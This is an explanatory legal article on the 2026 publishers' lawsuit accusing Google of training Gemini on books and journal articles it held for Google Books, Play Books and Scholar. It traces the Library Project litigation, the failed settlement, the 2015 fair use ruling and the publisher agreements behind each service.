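# The claim that Google trained Gemini on books publishers had supplied for limited uses

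## What the July 2026 lawsuit says about books supplied to Google

On July 10, 2026, three publishers, a novelist and the novelist's company sued Google for copyright infringement in the federal district court for the Southern District of New York. In the case, *Hachette Book Group v. Google*, they accuse Google of copying millions of books and journal articles without permission to build Gemini, the family of AI models behind its chatbot and many of its other products. Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Google took the text from several sources, including the books and articles it held for three older services: Google Books, which lets people search inside books; Google Play Books, which sells ebooks; and Google Scholar, which searches academic literature. Publishers had supplied many of these copies for purposes that the plaintiffs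 describe as strictly limited. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on the allegation that Google used the copies from these services to train its models.

### The plaintiffs and the proposed class

Hachette Book Group publishes general-interest books under imprints such as Little, Brown and Company. Cengage Learning publishes textbooks, and Elsevier publishes scientific and medical work, including the journals *The Lancet* and *Cell*. Scott Turow writes legal thrillers, and his company, S.C.R.I.B.E., Inc., owns the copyrights in his published books. The plaintiffs name 17 sample works, including Turow's *Presumed Innocent*, N.K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*, N. Gregory Mankiw's textbook *Principles of Economics* and five Elsevier journal articles. They allege that Google copied each one "in multiple ways", but they do not say which Google service held which title.

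The five plaintiffs also want to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but a judge would first have to certify the class, and none has done so. The proposed class covers legal or beneficial owners of registered copyrights in books with an International Standard Book Number (ISBN). It also covers owners of registered copyrights in journal articles with either a Digital Object Identifier (DOI), which identifies the article, or an International Standard Serial Number (ISSN), which identifies the journal. A beneficial owner is typically an author who has signed the copyright over to a publisher in return for royalties. The definition is limited to works that Google copied without the owner's authorization, whether from its own services, from the web or while developing and training its models.

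The owner must also have registered the work with the US Copyright Office either within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Google copied or distributed it. These deadlines are probably there because of statutory damages, which a court sets within a fixed range without proof of actual loss. US law generally lets an owner claim them only if they registered the work before the infringement or within three months of publication.

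### What training copies, and the four counts

Three of the four counts rest on the reproduction right, a copyright owner's exclusive right to copy a work and to decide who else may copy it. A company can infringe this right with a copy that no outsider ever sees. For these counts, the plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that Gemini has shown anyone a page of their books, although they also allege that it has.

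A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of existing writing, which the developer has to copy more than once. First the developer acquires a work or sets it aside as training material; this is the source copy. Software then loads the text from storage into working memory, cleans it and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a form the model can process. During training, the software adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers that represent the statistical relations between tokens. The finished model consists of these numbers, but it can memorize passages and reproduce them. The plaintiffs print a section of Mankiw's textbook beside an almost identical text that they say Gemini produced. They also say Google repeats the copying for each new model.

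The four counts follow this sequence. "Gemini models" has a wide sense in them: it covers Gemini and its forerunners LaMDA, PaLM and Bard.

| Count | What the plaintiffs say Google did | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Copied works from Google Books and other Google services | Reproduction right, Copyright Act |
| II | Copied works by downloading web scrapes (bulk copies of web pages), including text from pirate sites and from behind paywalls | Reproduction right, Copyright Act |
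| III | Copied works again while developing and training the Gemini models | Reproduction right, Copyright Act |
| IV | Removed or altered copyright notices, authors' names and similar information | Digital Millennium Copyright Act |

Count I contains the allegation about the books that Google already held. The plaintiffs plead Count III, which concerns later acts of copying, as separate and distinct. But they allege that the works in the training set came mainly from Google's services and the web, so if they failed to prove that Google drew on its services, Count III would cover only the works scraped from the web. Part of Count IV would fail too, because some of the notices that Google allegedly removed were in books and articles from the services.

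Count I does not depend on Count III in the same way, because it could succeed for a book that Google copied as possible training material but never used. In *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference* (2026), a letter to the New York judge, Google's lawyers list "works copied but not used to train" among the theories that the plaintiffs have added to those in an older suit. The older suit, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, is a proposed class action by authors and artists that has been pending in California since 2023. The Association of American Publishers, the publishers' trade body, gives the same difference as a reason for suing separately, writing in *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Google* that important claims fall outside the class proposed in California. Splitting the counts also protects the plaintiffs in one likely outcome,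 where a court excuses the training but still finds that Google had no right to make the source copies.

### The allegation in paragraphs 52 to 62

According to the plaintiffs, publishers and authors agreed to supply works to Google for specific uses. They provided works for Google Books so that people could search them and see a few lines around the search term. They supplied ebooks to Google Play Books for sale, and journal articles to Google Scholar so that its search engine could direct readers to places where they could lawfully get them. The plaintiffs call the three services "limited-purpose programs" in their complaint and say nobody authorized Google to copy works supplied to any of them for AI training.

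The plaintiffs allege that Google copied "millions" of works it had obtained for these purposes and trained its commercial models on them. In paragraph 61, they say more specifically that Google used the works to train "early iterations of the Gemini Models". Given the wide sense of that term, an early iteration could be LaMDA, which Google introduced in 2021, rather than a model the public knew as Gemini. The plaintiffs also allege, in general terms, that Google copies its training material again for each new model. But in the passage on the limited-purpose programs, they name no specific model and do not say that any current version of Gemini was trained directly on the copies from these services.

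The plaintiffs also assert in paragraph 62 that the copying infringed the reproduction right "regardless of any subsequent use of those copies in model training". On this view, Google infringed as soon as it made the source copy. The plaintiffs allege that Google knew it lacked permission, and they quote internal documents, mostly about Google Play Books, to support this. Knowledge matters because the maximum statutory damages rise from $30,000 to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, meaning knowing or reckless.

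The figure of "millions" is an allegation, like the complaint's other claims, and the plaintiffs do not derive it from a list. Elsewhere they write that Google infringed "likely millions" of works by all routes together, and when discussing the size of the class they refer to "many thousands of copyrights". They concede that they do not yet know which works Google copied, how many times, or where it kept the copies, and they ask the court to order Google to identify the books it used. These gaps are not unusual in a complaint, because Google holds the records.

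The plaintiffs are also imprecise about Google Books. They state that publishers "provided" works for it, and a paragraph later that Google assembled it without getting their permission to copy anything. Both statements can be true if they refer to different copies. In the Library Project, Google borrowed print books from libraries and scanned them without asking publishers, while in the Partner Program, publishers supplied books under an agreement. The terms of that agreement matter for Partner Program books. A 2015 appeals court ruled that Google's copying of library books for search was lawful, so the argument over those books is about how far that ruling reaches. Count I covers both kinds of book without separating them.

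### Permission, fair use and the contrast with pirated books

A license is permission from a copyright owner to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, and its scope is the range of uses it covers. For example, a publisher can let a shop sell an ebook without letting it publish a translation. The plaintiffs argue that training AI on the supplied books was outside the license scope.

Even copying without any permission is lawful if it counts as fair use, a defense that US courts judge by four factors in the Copyright Act:

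- The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether it is commercial, and whether it is transformative, which means that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's.
- The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel generally gets stronger protection than a factual article.
- How much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was. Training normally takes in whole works, though copying all of a book does not rule out fair use.
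- The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the factors together, and the first and last can favor opposite sides. In June 2025 a California judge, Vince Chhabria, held that Meta's training on copyrighted books was fair use on the record before him. According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025), he added that the plaintiffs might very well have won with evidence of market dilution, the harm to a book's market from large numbers of competing works generated by AI. The New York plaintiffs allege market dilution at length. They also allege lost licensing fees, and point out that Google already pays the Associated Press, Reddit and Shutterstock for training content.

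Most of the public argument over AI and books has been about piracy. The Next Web's *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training* notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies. In a piracy claim, the plaintiff can attack how the developer got the book, because no one with rights in it had allowed the site it came from to offer it. Google held the copies at issue in Count I with someone's permission, or under a court ruling that its scanning was fair use. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that Google then made a new copy for a purpose that neither the permission nor the ruling covered, so the terms on which Google got each book matter in a way they would not for a pirated file. These arrangements could also hurt Google, because it was already dealing with many of the companies whose consent the plaintiffs say it needed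 and could have asked them.

The contrast also creates a problem of proof. The plaintiffs allege that all their sample works were also in Z-Library, a large pirate collection, and that Google's web-scraped training data included text from one of Z-Library's sites. A near-verbatim passage from Gemini may be good evidence that a book's text was in the training data, but it cannot show whether the text came from a publisher's ebook file, a library scan or a pirate site. Gemini's answers about its training cannot show this either. The plaintiffs quote the chatbot confirming that it drew on training data for *The Fifth Season*, but a language model has no reliable record of what it was trained on. Proof of Count I has to come from Google's files and the people who assembled the data.

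### Google's response

The Next Web reported that Google did not respond to requests for comment on the suit. Google's earliest known reaction came in a court paper in the California case on July 14, four days after the New York filing. In that paper, Google (2026) called the suit a "competing" class action and wrote that it would address the "overlapping filing in due course".

In its letter to the New York judge, which followed on August 10, Google argued only that the case belongs in California. Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on that request on October 8 and reserved decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). Google's lawyers mentioned the disputed books in one sentence of the letter, writing that the plaintiffs "feature information about Google Books" that had emerged in the California case during discovery,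 the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Google thereby identified the source of some of the plaintiffs' material, but neither admitted nor denied copying the books. No public statement from Google answering that part of the suit has come to light.

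## 2004 to 2015: the scanned library books and what the courts allowed

In December 2004 Google announced the Library Project, a plan to scan the print collections of major research libraries and make the text searchable. Publishers did not supply these scans, so no publisher's license governs how Google may use them. The limits come from copyright law, as a federal appeals court applied it in 2015, and from Google's contracts with the libraries.

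### How the Library Project worked

Google began its library scanning project with Harvard, Oxford, Stanford, the University of Michigan and the New York Public Library, according to the Illinois News Bureau. The University of California, Columbia, Princeton, Ghent University in Belgium, Keio University in Japan and the Austrian National Library also took part. In 2007 a consortium of Midwestern universities, now the Big Ten Academic Alliance, signed a joint contract with Google. The contract defined books still in copyright separately from those in the public domain, which anyone may copy.

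Each library chose the books it would submit. Google scanned the pages, converted the images to machine-readable text, and indexed it. It also kept the images, partly so it could extract the text again as text-recognition software improved. Judge Denny Chin (2011), in *Authors Guild v. Google Inc*, put the total at more than 12 million books, millions of them still under copyright. By October 2015 the total had passed 20 million, according to the appeals court ruling, the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015). The vast majority were nonfiction, and most were out of print.

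Anyone can search the collection for free. A search lists the books that contain a word and the number of times it appears in each. For many books, it also shows a few lines around the word, a feature called snippet view. Google showed no advertising to people searching the collection and took no payment when they followed its links to buy a book.

In return for lending the books, the libraries got digital copies. Each library could use the Google Return Interface to download the images and text of only the books it had submitted. By 2015 the libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million copies. The University of Michigan, which offered Google its seven million volumes, told its community that the library would "receive and own a high quality digital copy" to use for its own purposes.

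### What the library contracts allowed

Some of the contracts became public through the lawsuit. The *Joint Appendix*, a set of documents the two sides submitted to the appeals court, includes agreements Google signed with Michigan in June 2005 and with the University of California.

The stated purpose of California's agreement was to digitize books and include them in Google's services. The parties defined those services as Google products and services available over computer networks, which covers more than book search. The university committed at least 2.5 million volumes and promised to make reasonable efforts to provide 3,000 books a day once the work was under way. Google generally had to have each book back on the shelf within 15 business days.

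Michigan could use its copies in services on its own website, but it had to limit automated access to them, for instance with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated programs should avoid. It also had to make reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from downloading the copies for commercial purposes or passing them on. Stanford's looser contract let it give access to people at partner libraries and other research institutions, and let authorized individuals print or download up to ten percent of the collection. The Second Circuit read these terms as subject to copyright law, because the contract also required Stanford to obey it.

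Google and Michigan likewise agreed to follow copyright law in carrying out their contract. Google promised to defend Michigan and pay any damages if someone sued over the scanning or over Michigan's receipt of its copy. Michigan accepted the same responsibility for its own later use of that copy. Google expressly declined to guarantee that the project did not infringe anyone's rights.

A library could not license the copying of a book whose copyright it did not own, however broadly a contract defined Google's services. Buying a printed book does not give the buyer the right to reproduce it. Google therefore relied on fair use as its legal basis for scanning books still in copyright.

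### The 2005 lawsuits and the proposed settlement

Authors and publishers sued Google separately in September and October 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Google Library Project*. The authors proposed a class action and asked for damages and an injunction, a court order to stop. The publishers asked only for an injunction. They included McGraw-Hill, Pearson Education, Simon & Schuster and John Wiley. None of the three publishers suing Google in 2026 was a named plaintiff.

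In 2005, the publishers objected to the scanning itself. Their lawyer, Bruce Keller, later told Chin that they had sued over the copying of whole books without permission, adding, "We were not so concerned about what uses were made." The plaintiffs in 2026 take a similar position on source copies, but they also rely heavily on the purpose of the copying, because a court has since held that scanning for search was lawful.

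Negotiations began in 2006, and in October 2008 the parties filed a proposed settlement. The Authors Guild's *Settlement Agreement* (2008) would have allowed Google to sell subscriptions to the whole database, sell online access to single books, and place advertising on book pages. Copyright owners would have received 63 percent of the revenue through a new registry, which would also have looked for owners who had not come forward. Google would have paid at least $45 million for books it had already scanned, with a minimum of $60 for each book whose owner made a valid claim.

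Hundreds of objections followed, and the parties signed an amended version in November 2009. According to Baylor University, the main change in coverage was that the settlement would now include only books registered with the US Copyright Office or published in the United Kingdom, Australia or Canada. The governments of the United States, Germany and France still objected, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *The Amended Google Book Settlement*.

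Under both versions, Google could display an out-of-print book unless the owner told it to stop, but it needed the owner's express permission to display any part of a book that was still on sale. It did not need that permission for uses the public would never see.

### Non-display uses and internal research

The parties defined non-display uses as those "that do not display Expression from Digital Copies" of books to the public. Expression generally meant three or more consecutive words of protected text. The definition's examples include full-text indexing, automatically generated lists of a chapter's key terms, and "internal research and development using Digital Copies". The definition is the same in the 2008 and 2009 versions.

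The settlement would therefore have let Google use the scans for internal research. In section 2.2 of the *Amended Settlement Agreement* (2009), copyright owners authorize non-display uses in Google's book search and in "other Google Products and Services". Section 3.4 extends the permission to in-print books. A publisher could have kept every page of a current bestseller out of Google's search results, and Google could still have analyzed the full text internally.

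Owners could have prevented this by having the book removed, but they had a limited time to ask. If they asked by April 5, 2011, neither Google nor the libraries would have had access to the digital copies, except in backups. If they asked after that but by March 9, 2012, Google could still have used its copies to supply libraries and to host a collection for researchers. After March 9, 2012, an owner could have stopped Google from scanning a book it had not yet scanned, but could only have restricted the display and sale of a book it had. Some authors objected that the deal gave them no control over non-display uses and no income from them.

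The agreement had separate rules for outside researchers. It allowed "non-consumptive research", meaning computer analysis in which nobody reads substantial parts of a book for its content. The listed examples included research on automated translation and natural language processing, the use of software to analyze human language. A for-profit company could take part only if both Google and the registry agreed in writing. Google's own non-display uses did not need the registry's consent.

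It is debatable whether the permission would have covered a commercial language model trained on the scans. The reference to other Google products favors a broad reading, as does the loose phrase "internal research and development." But section 2.2 confined Google to the activities set out in the agreement, and a model that reproduced passages for its users would have displayed expression to the public. No court had to decide, because the agreement never took effect.

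### Why Judge Chin rejected the deal

On March 22, 2011, Chin rejected the amended settlement, concluding that it "would simply go too far". He thought a universal digital library would benefit many people, and he found that most of the usual tests for a class settlement favored approval. But about 6,800 class members had opted out, a number he considered extremely high.

His main reason was that the authors had sued over scanning and the display of short excerpts, while the settlement would have let Google sell entire books. Google's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the company would not have tried to defend scanning and selling whole books without permission. A class action can settle claims about past conduct, but in Chin's view the parties were using this one to set up a future business and to release Google from liability for things it had not yet done.

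Chin was also troubled that the agreement would bind owners who did nothing. In an ordinary class action, a silent member gives up a claim for money over a past wrong, but under this settlement that member would have granted Google a license to use their books in future. The Copyright Act restricts involuntary transfers of an author's rights, and Chin thought the objectors might be right that the settlement broke this rule, though he did not decide the question. He suggested that many of the concerns would ease if the deal covered only owners who opted in, a remark that Writer Beware's *Judge Chin Denies Google Book Settlement* (2011) highlighted for authors.

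James Grimmelmann, a law professor who followed the case closely, argued in The Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011) that the release of future claims decided the matter. By his count, the legal analysis behind that holding took up about five of the opinion's 48 pages. On this reading, Chin's rejection of the settlement had little to do with non-display uses as such. Chin noted in his summary that the settlement would give Google the right to make non-display uses of in-print books, but he did not rule on whether Google could lawfully do internal research on the scans without a settlement.

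Google never got the license. Owners' permission for non-display uses was to begin only after a court approved the agreement and any appeals ended, which never happened. Google kept the scans and went on adding to them, but for any use of a copyrighted library book it had to rely on fair use or make a separate deal with the owner.

### The publishers settle and the authors go on

In October 2012 the publishers and Google announced a private settlement of the publishers' suit. US publishers could leave their books and journals in the Library Project or have Google remove them, and those that left them in could receive a digital copy for their own use. The parties kept the other terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether those terms covered non-display uses. The settlement did not need a judge's approval because it bound only the parties to the suit, and it left the question of fair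 use unanswered.

The authors continued their lawsuit, and Chin certified their class in May 2012. The next year the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set the certification aside and told him to consider fair use first. He ruled for Google in November 2013. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, appealed along with three authors: Jim Bouton, who wrote the baseball memoir *Ball Four*; Betty Miles, a children's novelist; and Joseph Goulden, who wrote a book about Washington law firms.

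The authors had already lost a related case. Some of the participating libraries had pooled their copies in a nonprofit service called HathiTrust, and in 2014 the Second Circuit held that making those copies and using them for full-text search was fair use. HathiTrust's search gave page numbers but showed no text, whereas Google showed snippets and had a commercial motive. On October 16, 2015, the same court ruled unanimously that these differences did not make Google's use unfair.

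### The 2015 ruling, factor by factor

Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, began by describing the purpose of copyright as expanding public knowledge by giving authors an incentive to write. He then went through the four fair use factors.

On the purpose and character of the use, the court called searching the text of books a "highly transformative purpose". Google copied the books to provide information about them, such as which ones contain a certain term, rather than to offer them for reading. Leval distinguished this from changing a work's form. A translation or a film of a novel also transforms it in the everyday sense, but the right to make one belongs to the copyright owner. Someone who copies another person's work also needs a justification for taking it, and the usual ones are commenting on the work or giving information about it.

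The court thought snippets strengthened the case for search because they show how a book uses a search term. For example, a reader looking for books on Einstein's theories may find one that uses the name 39 times, and the snippets could show that Einstein is the author's cat.

The court also approved of a form of text mining, the computer analysis of large collections of writing. Google's public "ngrams" tool shows how often a word or phrase appears in books from different periods, so a historian can trace, for example, when Americans switched from "the United States are" to "the United States is". Leval discussed the tool briefly and included it in his finding that Google's purpose was transformative. The authors had not challenged any internal research project at Google, and the court did not discuss one.

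Google's profit motive did not change the result. The company earned nothing directly from the book search functions, but the authors argued that those functions reinforced its dominance of web search. The court replied that most accepted kinds of fair use, including news reporting and book reviews, are normally commercial. It said a profit motive should not outweigh a convincing transformative purpose when the copy does not compete with the original.

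The **nature of the work** had almost no influence on the court's decision. The court described all three authors' books as factual but did not count that in Google's favor, and it added that its view would have been the same if they had been fiction.

**Amount used.** Google had copied every book in full. The court accepted this because a search of half a book cannot tell a reader reliably whether a word appears in it. What mattered more was how much of the text the public could see, and here Google had built in many restrictions:

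- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or about three lines.
- A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book and no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, even from another computer, brought up the same ones.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten, which together made up about 22 percent of the text.
- It turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines might be all that a reader wanted.
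- From 2005 it removed any book from snippet view if the owner asked.

The authors' lawyers tested these limits by paying researchers to search the three authors' books over several weeks. The researchers saw less than 16 percent of any book, mostly in scattered fragments. Leval wrote that a continuous block of that size would have raised "a very different question".

**Effect on the market.** The court concluded that snippets were not a meaningful substitute for a book, since assembling them would cost far more in labor than buying a copy. It conceded that snippets would cause some lost sales. For example, a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find the year, 1921, in a snippet of a biography without needing the book. But copyright does not protect facts, so the biographer has no right to be paid for the date. Harm counts against fair use only if it is significant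 and comes from readers using the copy in place of the author's protected writing.

The authors also claimed they had lost licensing income. They pointed to paid markets for digital books, to the payments in the rejected settlement, and to the licenses under which publishers let Google show longer extracts through its Partner Program. The court held that these markets were different from Google's search because they let people read substantial parts of a book. An author's exclusive rights do not cover supplying the kind of information about a book that the search provides.

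### Security, the libraries' copies and the limits of the holding

Even without snippets, storing millions of complete books creates a risk that hackers could steal the collection and give it away. The court wrote that unreasonably exposing an author's work to that risk might well defeat a fair use defense, even if the use was otherwise fair. But Google kept the scans on computers isolated from the public internet and protected them with the same security it used for its own confidential information. The authors' expert praised Google's resources and technical talent, and the authors could not identify any thefts.

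The court also upheld the copies that Google made for the libraries. A library could lawfully scan its own books to make them searchable, so it could hire Google to scan them. If a library later misused its copies, the copyright owners could sue the library, and they could also sue Google if it had knowingly encouraged the misuse. The court had no evidence that any library had misused its copies or that Google had encouraged it.

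Leval opened his analysis by writing that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". He held that Google's copying was fair for search and snippet view, "at least as snippet view is presently designed". His finding on security was limited to the evidence then before the court. He wrote that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had instead made the digitized books themselves available to the public.

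On December 31, 2015, the Authors Guild (2015) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts disagreed about what makes a use transformative. According to the Guild, three of them required the new use to produce new expression, meaning or message, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits accepted word-for-word copying for a different purpose that did not involve communicating the author's expression. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016, and the ruling stood.

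### How the 2026 complaint treats the scans

In paragraphs 55 to 57 of the complaint in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Google LLC*, the plaintiffs treat the library scans, like the books publishers supplied, as material Google held for a limited purpose. But publishers set no purpose for the scans, so the plaintiffs cannot accuse Google of exceeding a publisher's license unless they can point to a separate agreement, such as one reached in or after 2012.

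They rely instead on the Second Circuit, which they say found the copying fair "only because" Google did it for search and snippets. The word "only" is theirs; the court held that copying for those functions was fair and did not rule on uses nobody had asked it about. In 2025, courts began to address the separate question of how far that reasoning helps a company that trains AI on the same books.

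The library contracts probably give the plaintiffs little independent help. Publishers did not sign them, and people outside a contract usually cannot enforce it. Michigan and Google also promised to follow copyright law, but whether they kept that promise depends on fair use.

The lack of a license does not necessarily weaken this part of the claim. Google can argue that its agreements with publishers allowed what it did with the books they supplied, but it has no such agreement for the library scans. If the plaintiffs show that Google copied those scans again to train its models, Google will have to justify that copying because, as the Second Circuit noted, the party that relies on fair use has to prove it.

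## 2004 to 2023: the agreements under which publishers supplied books and articles

Publishers also sent book files directly to Google for the Partner Program and Google Play Books, and let its software collect journal articles for Google Scholar. Unlike the library scans, these works came with some form of permission from the owner. The plaintiffs do not quote any agreement in their complaint, and its only exhibit is a list of copyright registrations.

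Google's public policies for the three services describe search, sample pages and ebook sales, and grant no right to train AI models on the works. For books, however, the policies only supplement a contract that each publisher accepts when it opens an account, and that contract mainly determines the scope of the license. A publisher may not have signed any agreement for Scholar.

### The Partner Program

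Google started the program in October 2004 under the name Google Print, two months before it announced the Library Project. A publisher could mail in a printed book for Google to scan, or upload a PDF. Google later also accepted EPUB, the standard ebook format. The Authors Guild's *Press FAQs* (2008) named the Partner Program and the Library Project as the two main sources of content for Google Book Search, as Google Books was then called.

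*Google Books Search Settlement* (2009), a notice about the proposed settlement, describes the Partner Program as one "under which Google gets permission from publishers". That permission let Google show readers a few whole pages of a book instead of only snippets. Readers could also follow links to shops and libraries that had the book. By December 2008, Google counted more than 20,000 publishers and authors as partners.

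Google presented the program to publishers as marketing. In *Information for Publishers and Authors*, a web page from the same month, it offered them "a new audience of readers". On another page, Google told publishers that they could earn advertising revenue from a book even if it was out of print. They could also see how many people viewed its pages and clicked on a link to buy it, which might help them decide whether to reprint it.

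The plaintiffs describe the purpose more narrowly, saying that publishers and authors supplied works for Google Books for the "express, limited purpose" of making them searchable. This leaves out the sample pages, the advertising and the links to sellers. The omission probably does little harm to their case, because all of these uses lead readers to the publisher's own book, while training a model to write its own text does not.

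The plaintiffs could have more trouble with the word "express". A purpose is express if someone stated it, and the complaint does not say where Google or the publishers did so. The plaintiffs also do not allege that any agreement forbade AI training. They allege that publishers and authors "never authorized" it, which would be true even if the agreements did not mention AI training.

### The contract behind the Partner Program

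Publishers manage their books on a website called the Partner Center. In the program policies that were online in April 2026, Google refers to "the Terms and Conditions you sign upon creating a Partner Center account". It reserves the right to change the policies at any time and makes publishers responsible for keeping up with them.

Publishers must supply the complete text of each book, so Google holds full copies even of books that it displays only in part. The April 2026 policies also require applicants to have the right to submit the book, and they exclude journals and magazines. Google accepts books without an ISBN, although an older set of its answers for authors required one. Partner Program books without an ISBN fall outside the class proposed in New York.

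The policies do not cover the points that matter most to the lawsuit:

- whether Google may analyze the files for its own research
- whether it may use them to improve other products
- whether it must delete them when a publisher withdraws a book.

If the signed terms list particular uses, such as indexing a book and showing sample pages, the plaintiffs can argue that training is not on the list. If the terms let Google use the files to improve its services in general, Google can argue that this includes training a model. The failed settlement of 2008 and 2009 would have allowed internal research and development on the library scans, which shows that Google and publishers could write the broader kind of clause. A similar clause in the Partner Program terms would be Google's best argument from the contract. Its absence would help the plaintiffs, since Google and publishers had by then negotiated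 over such uses.

A court would also need the contract terms in force when Google made each copy, because the alleged copying may go back to LaMDA in 2021. The policies of April 2026 are weak evidence of what a publisher had agreed to five years earlier, particularly as Google could change them at any time.

If Google had scanned a book at a library and was showing snippets of it, the publisher could also add the book to the Partner Program and "upgrade" it to sample pages, as Google put it. Google could then have two copies of the same title, a library scan that depended on fair use and a file the publisher had supplied under contract.

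### From Google Editions to Google Play Books

Google needed further permission from publishers to sell ebooks. In 2010 it planned a store called Google Editions. *Google Editions* (2010), a help text for publishers, explains how they could take part. Until then, readers could view only a limited percentage of a Partner Program book. The store would let US publishers sell access to the whole text through Google's own site and other retailers. Publishers could include all their books or choose individual titles, but first they had to sign in to their Partner Program account and agree to a "Terms addendum".

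Google opened the store in December 2010 as the Google eBookstore and made it part of Google Play in March 2012. Publishers still had to join the Partner Program and then accept separate terms for Google eBooks, according to *How to Add Google as a Retailer*, a guide from the ebook distributor INscribe Digital. By April 2013, publishers could manage both from one account, where they uploaded EPUB and PDF files, set prices and removed books, according to an index of help pages from Google.

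An ebook on sale could thus fall under at least two sets of terms, and Google could use it in two services. PublishDrive's *Google Play special terms*, a help page from another distributor, explains that a book on Google Play automatically appears in Google Books, though a book in Google Books does not automatically go on sale. The plaintiffs treat Google Books and Google Play Books as separate programs with separate purposes. For a book in both, they would have to show that neither set of terms allowed the copying.

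Google sold ebooks both directly and as an agent for publishers. Under its terms for ebook buyers, Google is the seller in a direct sale, and the publisher is the seller in an agency sale. A publisher outside the agency model only recommends a price, and Google may charge a different one. Neither kind of sale in itself allows Google to use the file for another purpose, but publishers on different models may have signed different contracts.

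Under the Play Books policies online in August 2026, Google encrypts ebooks unless the publisher turns the protection off, and publishers control how much text a buyer can copy and paste. Google recommends allowing at least 10 percent and requires 20 percent for rentals. These settings restrict readers, not Google. They make it less plausible that a publisher that limited copying by its customers meant to let Google copy the whole book for an unrelated product, but a judge would look first at the contract.

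Such a contract should exist for every publisher in the store. A distributor that handles other companies' books signs a Client Services Agreement with Google. Under the August 2026 policies, each publisher it represents also needs its own agreement with Google. Small publishers probably accepted the standard form.

### Later terms on AI features for ebooks

The same policies include a rule about Book insights, a feature Google built with Gemini that recaps what readers have read so far and answers questions about a book's themes and characters. Google launched it in June 2026 (Google, *3 ways Book insights helps you get more from your reading*). By September it covered more than a million English-language ebooks (Dikker, 2026, *Book insights in Google Play Books is now available*).

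Publishers decide whether to make their books available for Book insights. Customers can use the feature only with books they have bought or are renting. They cannot copy the answers, and Google does not store them after the session ends. The rule does not mention training.

Google also lets readers bring some ebooks they own into Gemini Notebook, which can turn them into audio summaries and infographics. In August 2026, Android Authority reported that the tool worked with more than 100,000 titles from publishers including Bloomsbury, Macmillan, O'Reilly Media and Penguin Random House. The article named none of the three publishers suing Google.

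Both features came years after LaMDA, so they cannot show what publishers had agreed to when Google allegedly copied their books. But by 2026, under the rule on Book insights, Google let publishers sell an ebook without accepting an AI feature based on it. The plaintiffs could argue that an ordinary sales agreement had never covered AI. Google could answer that it offered publishers the choice for business reasons, and that training is internal, whereas Book insights shows customers text about a particular book.

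### How Google Scholar gets its articles

Google launched Scholar in November 2004. A program called a crawler downloads articles from publishers' websites, so publishers do not normally send Scholar anything. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, in the version online in August 2026, explains how to prepare a site for the crawler. The crawler looks for links to articles and fetches each one as a web page or a searchable PDF of up to five megabytes. Other software then identifies the title, the authors and the works cited. The crawler returns from time to time to collect new articles and check that the old ones are still there.

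A publisher that charges for its articles can take part by letting the crawler read the full text while showing other visitors less. Under Google's rules, anyone who clicks on a search result must be able to see at least the complete abstract or the first full page without logging in.

Publishers have a good reason to let Google Scholar's crawler read their paywalled articles. An article may exist in several versions, such as a free draft on the author's website and the final text in a journal. Google tells publishers in Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* that it groups these versions and treats the publisher's as the main one, but only if it can read the full text. Grouping also combines the citations to all the versions, which can raise the article in search results.

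Scholar also automatically includes scholarly works from Google Book Search, where Google directs anyone whose document is too large for Scholar's crawler. A textbook could therefore appear in Scholar even if its publisher had supplied it only to the Partner Program. The Partner Program does not accept journals, so if Google took Elsevier's five sample articles from one of the three services, it most likely got them through Scholar, unless it had scanned the journals at a library.

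### Whether publishers "supplied" articles to Scholar for a limited use

Google Scholar's inclusion guidelines are instructions for website operators about file formats and page layout. They do not cover rights, and publishers do not sign them. A large publisher such as Elsevier may have a separate written agreement with Google, for example about access to its paywalled articles, but the plaintiffs do not describe one. They say only that authors and publishers give Google "access to full digital copies of millions of journal articles" to power Scholar's search engine, and that nothing in Scholar authorizes training.

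Without a signed license, any limit on Google's use has to come from what the two sides did and what Google told publishers. Google said it would index their articles and make them searchable on Google and Google Scholar. A publisher that opened its site on that basis plainly accepted the copying that search requires. Its acceptance of AI training is much harder to infer, but there may be no clause that excludes such training.

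A website's robots.txt file controls which pages a crawler may visit, not what the crawler's owner may do with the text afterward. In September 2023, Google introduced a separate robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, which let a website stay in Google's search results while refusing to let Google use its pages to train Bard and later models. Before then, publishers could not use robots.txt to allow Google's search crawler while refusing AI training. A publisher's failure to object through robots.txt in that period is therefore weak evidence that it consented to the training.

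Google's policy on stored copies could help either side. In the version of *Publisher Support* online in September 2026, Google promises that Scholar will "only cache articles and papers that don't have access restrictions". Read literally, this means Google does not keep copies of paywalled articles. The plaintiffs could then argue that Google broke the promise if it trained on a stored copy, while Google could argue that Scholar had no such copy to take. But elsewhere on the page, "cached" refers to copies that readers can open from a link in the search results. The promise may therefore cover only the copies Google shows people, in which case Google could still store the text of restricted articles internally to index it.

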